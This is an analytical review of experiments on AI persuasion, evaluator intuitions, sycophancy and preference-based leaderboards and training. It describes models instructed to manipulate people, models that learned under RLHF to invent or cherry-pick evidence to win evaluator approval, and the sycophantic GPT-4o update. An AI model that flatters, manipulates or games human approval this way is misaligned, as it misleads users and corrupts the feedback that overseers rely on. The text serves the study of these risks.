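With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

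Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is normally more persuasive than humans because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders. Ratings from the people being persuaded also fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points, and its ratings for understanding and enjoyment by about half as much.

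The experiment shows directly that speed and length matter, because the researchers controlled both. They did not randomly assign the number of claims, and the restrictions changed several things at once. For example, a persuadee who waits a minute and a half between short messages also has more time to think of objections. The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, as the team reports, the coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better. Perhaps the debaters used their facts more skilfully, which would fit the argument from lack of practice, though many of the AI's extra claims may have been unimportant.

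The 2025 experiments give firmer evidence that information helps AI persuade, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the models' strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. Moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which uses long, non-judgemental conversations, both did worse than the plain instruction, although researchers had thought them promising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments about elections, likewise reports that, of 27 strategies, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success.

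Other explanations have some support. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders, and that this seemed to account for part of its lead. In the 2026 experiments, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still outperformed them, so confident wording is unlikely to be a general cause. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), advisers discussed reasoning questions with students, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that persuasion depends on facts alone.

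### What practice adds

The 2025 experiments also tested the effect of giving a model something like practice. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with real people to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. At each turn, a chat model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that learning from real reactions added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, which was initially 7.3 points. For commercial models, it added only 0.6 points to an initial 9.8. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not detectably change their effect. So learning from real reactions can help, as the argument from practice implies, but the commercial models were already persuasive without it.

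The data may also cost less than the argument supposes. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so at £12 an hour the listeners' time comes to

56,283 × (9 ÷ 60) × £12 ≈ £101,000.

Surveys and recruitment fees would add to this, but a large developer could easily pay it.

One of the open models was Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. When the reward model chose Llama's replies, their effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. This is close to the check suggested earlier for general tests, in which researchers train one of two copies of a model to persuade and then compare them. The reward model only selected among replies that Llama could already write, leaving Llama's knowledge and reasoning unchanged, so a general test of Llama would not have shown that the combined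 system was about 50% more persuasive.

Ordinary training by a developer can have a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using a hundred times as much computing power in training would add 3.2 points. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the versions. Among models that had been through a developer's own training, the team found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Size is not the same as a general test score, but these results make it riskier to predict persuasiveness from such scores.

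### True and false claims

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect. They also asked persuadees whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was r = 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. A developer who relied on users to report dishonesty would therefore learn very little about how accurate its model was.

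An automated check, which agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, when they told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims look more like a by-product of its persuasiveness than a cause, because when the team told another model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a short conversation starts to run out of accurate ones.

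Developers may be able to make AI less persuasive when it argues for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for it or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

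People can also learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out the right answers. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser discussed five questions with each student. The last was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI argued for the wrong answer. When students saw the correct answer after every conversation, the AI changed their minds 67% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong still changed their minds 48% of the time, and its record made no significant difference. In another experiment, with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

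It is unclear why Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier of Claude's wrong answers while the students who got no feedback did not. The quiz takers may have known more. They got 70% of their questions right without help, whereas students averaged 47% when Jones and colleagues tried out their own questions. Political opinions often can't be checked against an answer key, so people arguing about immigration policy with a chatbot are probably more like the students who got no feedback.

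### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their persuadees back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This left the AI with a lead of 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision.

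More of the persuasive effect remains after shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third remained in the election experiments. In the 2026 follow-up, about 14% of the AI models' effect remained. These studies used different models and topics, so the figures don't show a single pattern of decline over time, but all suggest that most of the change from one conversation is temporary.

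The small effect that remained after ten months makes it less likely that participants were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they probably had little reason to keep doing so for that long. But this supports only the part of the effect that lasted, and some of the original 12.9 points could still have been politeness. The evidence for the AI's lead over human persuaders is stronger than the evidence for its total effect, because people who talked with humans could have been polite too.

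### What a sound persuasion test requires

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) argues that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. The experiments above suggest that, besides random assignment and a control group, a better test needs to cover several issues, since the AI's lead in 2026 ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the issue.

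"More persuasive than humans" means little unless the evaluator specifies which humans. Linch distinguishes the typical person, the typical professional and the best in the world, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. The canvassers and debaters were skilled, well paid and well prepared, but they were typing to strangers, which is not how they usually work. The platform also prevented them from copying and pasting, and from typing while they waited for a reply. A friend or a family doctor might do better than any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues list most of these limitations and say that speech or video might change the result. Tests with speech are feasible. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, describes one in which 4,300 US adults debated politics by phone with an AI, and whether the caller sounded male or female made no meaningful difference to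 persuasion.

The evaluator also has to try to make the model as persuasive as possible. The same models became more persuasive by more than 2 points when instructed to use facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. A test with default settings would show what an ordinary user encounters, but it would be less informative about what a political campaign with a good engineer could achieve. For the same reason, a result applies only to the version of the model tested, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

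An evaluator who wants to know why a model persuades people should change one thing at a time. Restricting the speed of the AI's replies in one group and their length in another would have shown which mattered more. Some questions should have known answers, as in the quiz, because otherwise a model that teaches people something and a model that deceives them can get the same score. For political questions, which often have no right answer, fact-checking the transcripts is the nearest substitute.

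Akbulut and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly tested public policy on people in the US and UK, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments have the same limitation. In two of the 2026 experiments, the share of people who left before giving a final rating differed between the groups, which can bias a comparison if the people who leave are the unconvinced ones. The AI still led when the team recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about who had left. Researchers should plan from the start to follow up some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues did follow up, but they had not preregistered this part of the study, meaning they had not published the plan for it in advance.

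A good test also produces dangerous data, because conversations labelled with how much each one persuaded the listener can be used to make models more persuasive, as the team did in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported both sets of experiments, does not allow researchers to share the transcripts, partly for this reason and partly because they often contain personal data. For the 2026 experiments, outsiders can download the ratings and claim counts and check the statistics, but can read only 24 of the conversations.

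## Why people misjudge what persuades, including what persuades them

A sound persuasion experiment takes weeks, so an evaluator in a hurry may instead read a few of the model's conversations and judge how convincing they are, or argue with the model herself and see whether it changes her mind. Both shortcuts depend on intuitions about persuasion, which are often poor. The evidence for this comes from campaign staff, students and online volunteers, so applying it to professional AI evaluators is an inference.

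### Predicting which message will work

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a persuasive message from a weak one. The researchers collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and tightening border security. One message from a pro-marijuana group cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported legalisation. To estimate each message's effect, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none, then asked for their opinions. Separately, 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public predicted those effects.

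Political professionals and members of the public were both barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The public overestimated how far messages would move people, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better. The professionals did poorly even though 91% of them said they worked directly on messaging, and those with more experience or more knowledge of the issue did no better than the rest.

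The forecasters may have had little to detect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the other side's arguments. On average, the choice made little difference. Small differences are also hard to measure. The experiment on campaign messages produced 67,215 answers, or at most about 390 per message. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for one message has a standard error of

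25 ÷ √390 ≈ 1.3 points,

and the difference between two messages has a standard error of about 1.8. Suppose one message really is 1 point more persuasive than another. An experiment of this size would put them in the right order only about 71% of the time, so a forecaster who always knew the truth would look wrong on 29% of such pairs. Noise like this would also shrink any advantage the professionals had, though with so many forecasters a large advantage should still have been visible.

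In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Democrats' and Republicans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. The forecasts were somewhat related to the results, but every group expected larger effects than occurred. The experts may have been more accurate partly because they knew that such messages usually have very little effect, which would improve their forecasts without helping them pick the best of the seven.

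For AI, these results probably apply best to comparisons between systems that are about equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found an 8-point gap between AI and ordinary people, and an evaluator reading both sets of conversations might well notice it. A gap of 1 or 2 points between a model and its successor is more like the gap between two campaign messages, and an evaluator is unlikely to notice it by reading the transcripts.

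### Asking the audience

A researcher can show people a message and ask how convincing they find it, instead of predicting its effect. Health campaigns often choose their adverts this way, using questionnaires or focus groups. The answers measure perceived persuasiveness, which is not the same as a persuasive effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* applies this distinction to AI, arguing that people can think more highly of a message without changing their attitudes.

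In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared ratings with measured effects for 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. That result alone is inconclusive, because a method that really was right 58% of the time would have only about an even chance of reaching significance with 151 pairs. But across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' order by rating and their order by effect was −0.05, or practically zero.

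An earlier review seems to contradict him. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people thought a message was and their attitudes afterwards. The figure includes a correction for imprecise measurement, which makes correlations look weaker than they are:

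corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of ratings × reliability of attitude measure).

If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for unreliability would raise an observed correlation of 0.33 to 0.41. Dillard and colleagues concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages.

O'Keefe answers that a correlation like this compares people, whereas a campaign needs to compare messages. The two comparisons can give different results, as an invented example shows. Four people read message A, a nurse's moving story about flu vaccination, and four others read message B, a dry list of figures. Each reader rates the message from 0 to 100, and the researchers record how many points the reader's opinion of vaccination rises.

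| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A: rating | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Message A: opinion change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Message B: rating | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Message B: opinion change | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

Readers who gave higher ratings generally changed their opinions more. The correlation across all eight readers is 0.53, stronger than the one in the 2007 review. But the nurse's story has the higher average rating and the smaller effect, so a campaign that relied on ratings would choose the less persuasive message. Adding more readers wouldn't fix this if they followed the same pattern.

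The correlation across people could even arise if neither message had any effect. Someone who already plans to get vaccinated may find any message on the subject convincing and then get vaccinated. O'Keefe cites studies that fit this explanation. For example, non-smokers rated antismoking messages as more effective than smokers did, and people recently tested for HIV gave higher ratings to messages recommending the test.

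Some evidence suggests that ratings reflect more than readiness to change. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, data from two surveys about frightening health messages, with 202 and 204 people, fitted better with perceived persuasiveness leading to persuasion than with the reverse. Even if this is right, the higher-rated message may not be the more persuasive one. In the invented example, each extra 10 points of rating could cause 2 points of opinion change, and the figures would still change opinions more, because at any given rating they move people 5 points further than the story does, an effect that readers' ratings miss.

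People may also have misjudged which messages would persuade early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers tested four messages further, and all four increased people's intention to follow health guidance compared with seeing no message. But across three studies, none consistently beat a standard public health message.

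Measured attitudes are a better guide to what persuades people than their ratings of how convincing a message is. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So an evaluator who wants to know which of two models would get more people vaccinated can probably find out by measuring changes in opinion, even if opinions change more than behaviour does. Asking the same people which model was more convincing would be less informative and take at least as long.

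### Looking for manipulation

Evaluators may also look for tactics they associate with persuasion, such as emotional pressure. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford writes that people tend to think of persuasion as manipulation and expect messages tailored to the individual to be especially powerful. He says the evidence suggests that facts are more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues also found in conversations with AI.

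Akbulut and colleagues tested how well manipulative tactics predict success, in nine experiments with 10,101 people (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). They randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. One group read one-sided information cards. The other two talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model not to deceive anyone. For the other, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

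The experiments covered three subjects:

- In public policy, participants discussed a national issue, such as reforming farm subsidies in India. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a non-profit.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a real bonus in the same way.
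- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial pack.

The non-profits, funds and supplements were fictional, as the researchers explained at the end.

The team checked whether belief grew stronger among people who began neutral or on the model's side, and whether it flipped among those who began on the other side. They also recorded whether participants made a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing the petition, and whether they made one that put their own money at stake. The table shows the statistically significant differences, where "manipulative AI" means the model instructed to manipulate and "plain AI" means the model given only a goal.

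| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | Both AIs beat the cards | Manipulative AI beat plain AI, and both beat the cards | Plain AI did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both AIs beat the cards | Both AIs beat the cards | Manipulative AI beat plain AI and the cards |
| Free commitment | Both AIs beat the cards | None | None |
| Commitment of money | None | Both AIs beat the cards | None |

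In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative AI's responses contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% of the plain AI's. An evaluator who counted tactics would have judged the manipulative version more than three times as bad, yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. The study could have missed a modest difference in persuasiveness, but counting tactics would still have greatly exaggerated it.

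The results in finance and health were less consistent. Instructions to manipulate did help in finance among people who already leaned toward the model's position, and in health among people who started out opposed to it. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the accuracy of their model judge, so nobody knows how many more tactics the manipulative version used in finance and health. Perhaps manipulation works better when people are choosing a fund or a supplement than when they are discussing politics. The results also depend on the cards, which were unusually persuasive in health. The team presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which participants may have found more convincing than search results or analysts' opinions.

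When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as it wanted. When it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings, their beliefs were more likely to change. Fear and guilt were also among the three most common tactics, so a simple count of tactics gives a lot of weight to ones that may backfire. These are only correlations, and the team did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

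Measuring the wrong outcome could mislead an evaluator too. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take action, although their existing beliefs were less likely to grow stronger. An evaluator who looked only at whether beliefs grew stronger would have thought the model less influential in India, when it may have been more influential there.

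Counting tactics still has a purpose. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, and the count measures how often a model attempts it. They consulted experts in psychology and other fields, and chose their eight tactics because these threaten people's ability to decide for themselves. The experts weren't predicting which tactics would succeed, so the results don't show that their intuitions about persuasion were wrong.

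### Judging one's own resistance

An evaluator who herself argues with the model has a different problem, because people tend to think they are harder to influence than others. Psychologists have studied this tendency in several forms.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people's judgement more readily than in one's own. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked students to rate themselves on personal qualities, and most rated themselves better than their fellow students. The researchers then told them that people tend to rate themselves too favourably, and asked whether this had affected their answers. Most insisted their ratings had been accurate or even too modest.

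People expect a message to influence others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, asked a class of graduate students about an election for governor of New York in which one candidate had attacked the other for not publishing his tax returns. Students who thought the attack would influence New Yorkers more than themselves far outnumbered those who thought the reverse. The experiment was small and informal, and Davison didn't measure whether the attack influenced anyone. Some of the students may have been right about themselves, though people can't all be harder to influence than average.

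Feeling invulnerable can also stop people from protecting themselves. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught students to recognise adverts that rely on fake experts, such as an actor posing as an authority. The lesson worked best when the researchers first showed the students that one of these adverts had fooled them. Telling students that such adverts could fool them was less effective.

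A recent experiment looked for something similar with AI. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and some bin bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customers' opinions or four actual reviews, and then whichever of these they hadn't yet seen. At every stage they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers made some of the summaries and sets of reviews positive and others negative, and measured a source's influence as

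influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction,

where direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. If someone's rating fell from 4 to 2 after a negative summary, the summary's influence was (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2.

Participants also ranked the sources by how helpful they had been, and usually put the reviews first. For buying decisions, the source they ranked higher was also the one with more measured influence 67.4% of the time. In 27.8% of cases they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced them more, and in 4.8% they made the opposite mistake. Wang, Goyal and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

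That is a plausible reading, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they asked about helpfulness, not influence. The order in which people read the sources also complicates this reading. Suppose someone reads a glowing summary and raises her rating from 3 to 5, the top of the scale. Equally glowing reviews can't raise it further, so their measured influence is zero. She might still reasonably say that the reviews helped more, because they convinced her the summary was right. Participants also had some idea of what had affected them, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, although the correlations were weak (about 0.2).

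People may notice that an AI is unreliable and still be persuaded by it. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen the AI argue for four wrong answers in a row later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them accepted its answer on the fifth question, whereas the researchers would have expected about 40% to switch by chance. The students had been unsure about this question from the start, so they had little else to go on. They also couldn't say whether the AI had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

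Knowing the subject didn't seem to help either. Jones and colleagues asked students to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise answered more questions correctly and were more confident, but the AI changed their minds about as often as anyone else's. Only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced", however, so this is weak evidence about whether the AI could mislead a physicist about physics.

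The AI succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with students who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of hard thinking. This trait was part of a questionnaire meant to measure how easily someone is persuaded, and the total score predicted a difference of about the same size. So people's descriptions of themselves do contain some information about their resistance to persuasion. But 4 points is small compared with the AI's success rate, which was 42% even when it argued against correct answers that students were confident about.

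### When a warning helps

If people underestimate AI's influence on them, telling them about it might help. Two research teams tried this in 2026 and got different results.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label during the conversation, and others saw one of three banners. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

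The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these two warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise and make amends.

The contrast between trust and influence is weaker than it sounds. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the smaller effects on trust. The margins of error include reductions of up to about 0.2, and Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that anything above 0.15 would matter. So the experiment gives no good evidence that the warnings protected people, but it doesn't rule out a little protection. It also can't show how much influence a warning could have removed, because everyone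 in it talked with the sycophantic chatbot. For that, the researchers rely on earlier experiments that included a less agreeable chatbot.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning meant to protect people from political persuasion by AI in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against the participant's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the opinion was near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present evidence selectively.

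Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1%, plus or minus about 11 points. In the experiment with Grok, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no significant difference. The warnings didn't noticeably reduce trust in AI in general.

The 48% is a share of all the change between the first answer and the last, because these experiments had no group that talked about something neutral. Some of that change would probably have happened anyway. Suppose unwarned people moved 8 points and warned people 4, but both would have moved 2 points without any persuasion. The total change fell by half, but the persuasive effect fell from 6 points to 2, or by 67%. The 48% could instead be too high, because people who have just read a warning about manipulation can guess that the researchers hope to see resistance,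 and may report less change than took place. Averaging in points instead of percentages gives a less striking reduction of 2.1 on the 100-point scale.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Took the user's side in a personal conflict | Usually argued against the user's political opinion |
| What the warning said | The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | AI can have motives, and may select its evidence |
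| Effect on trust | Less trust in this chatbot | No significant change in trust in AI generally |
| Effect on influence | No reliable reduction | About 48% less opinion change |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through the feeling of being understood, which their warnings didn't reduce. They cite earlier research in which flattery from other people still influenced its targets' behaviour after they recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that general warnings don't feel personally relevant because of the third-person effect. That would fit the experiment with fake experts, but the political warning worked despite being just as general.

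A simpler explanation is that ignoring the AI has different results in the two situations. If a warned user disregards everything the AI tells her, she goes back to what she thought before. In politics, that means she has resisted persuasion. After a quarrel with her sister, she may go back to thinking she was in the right, which is also what the sycophantic AI told her. Researchers could test this by recording people's views of the quarrel before and after the conversation, and by including people who already suspect they were in the wrong. If the explanation is correct, a warning should help those people most.

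### Would professional evaluators do better?

None of these studies tested how well professional AI evaluators predict or resist persuasion. The closest comparison is probably political professionals, who also judge persuasive messages for a living. They may seldom find out whether their judgements were right, because an election result doesn't show what effect one leaflet had. Evaluators who run controlled experiments do find out. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers, so evaluators might learn to recognise persuasive conversations by seeing many measured results. However, the debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues coached hardly became more persuasive, even though they could see how far each of their conversations had moved someone. That result may not apply to evaluators, because being persuasive and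 recognising persuasion may be different skills.

Researchers could test evaluators' judgement fairly cheaply by reusing conversations from past experiments. They could show evaluators pairs of transcript sets, each pair from two persuaders with different measured effects, and ask which set moved people more. Each set should contain several conversations because the result of a single one depends too much on the listener. If evaluators were right 58% of the time, like the ratings in O'Keefe's review, the test would need about 300 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing their judgement from guessing. The UK AI Security Institute could run the test with its own staff, so it wouldn't have to release the transcripts.

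## How flattery raises a model's ratings

Developers and leaderboards rely heavily on preference ratings, which are cheap to collect and cover questions with no answer key. But a user's vote doesn't show whether she preferred an answer because it was right or partly because it flattered her, so flattery counts as general quality.

### From a vote to a score

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Suppose a man asks whether he should open a second café. Both answers include a warning about the rent, but one opens with praise for his gift for business, and he votes for it. The site records his vote as a win for that model but doesn't record why he chose it.

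As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the leaderboard converts wins into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each AI model a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P = σ(β_A − β_B),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability formula, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Leaderboards often publish them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. One unit of β is 400 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 174 Elo points, so a model that wins a share P of its contests against another has a lead of

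400 × log₁₀(P ÷ (1 − P)).

Suppose two models are equally good and each wins half the time. The developer of one then makes it more flattering without changing anything else, including its accuracy. Of every 100 voters, 86 ignore the flattery and split evenly, 43 to 43, while the other 14 vote for the answer that flattered them. The flattering model now wins 57% of its contests, which gives it a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.57 ÷ 0.43) ≈ 49 points.

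A model would need a large improvement in accuracy to gain 49 points. If voters always chose a correct answer over a wrong one, and chose at random when both were right or both were wrong, a model's win rate would be 50% plus half its lead in accuracy. To win 57% of contests against a rival that is right 60% of the time, it would have to be right 74% of the time. Real voters often can't tell which answer is correct, so the lead would have to be even larger.

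Training with the same formula can increase flattery's advantage, whereas a leaderboard only records it. Developers collect pairs of answers with a verdict on each pair, and train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If flattery wins 57% of otherwise equal contests, an accurate reward model will add about 0.28 to the score of a flattering answer, since σ(0.28) ≈ 0.57. The chat model learns to flatter more, earns more favourable verdicts, and may supply the answers that people judge in the next round.

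### Approval without correctness

An early experiment showed that this kind of training can raise approval while hardly improving the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer.

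Training raised the share of answers that the evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved the model's accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained a second model to write programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little gain in correctness.

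The cause was similar to that of flattery, because the training rewarded whatever evaluators approved of, although none of this involved praising the evaluators. The short time limits also helped the models, since an evaluator with an afternoon to read the passage would presumably have caught more of the errors.

Since then, developers have added rewards that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether a program passes its tests. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, expects training on such checkable answers to reach its limits eventually, and training on human feedback never to be fully solved. A machine can't check advice about a café or a quarrel this way, so developers still need human judgments there, and relying on them went badly for one developer in 2025.

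### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

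An invented example shows how adding a reward for predicted thumbs-up can make training favour flattery. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

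OpenAI had four kinds of check before launch:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which can block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. A sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it.
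- Expert testers, who spent time talking with the model, did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

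The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether users were clicking because of better advice or more flattery.

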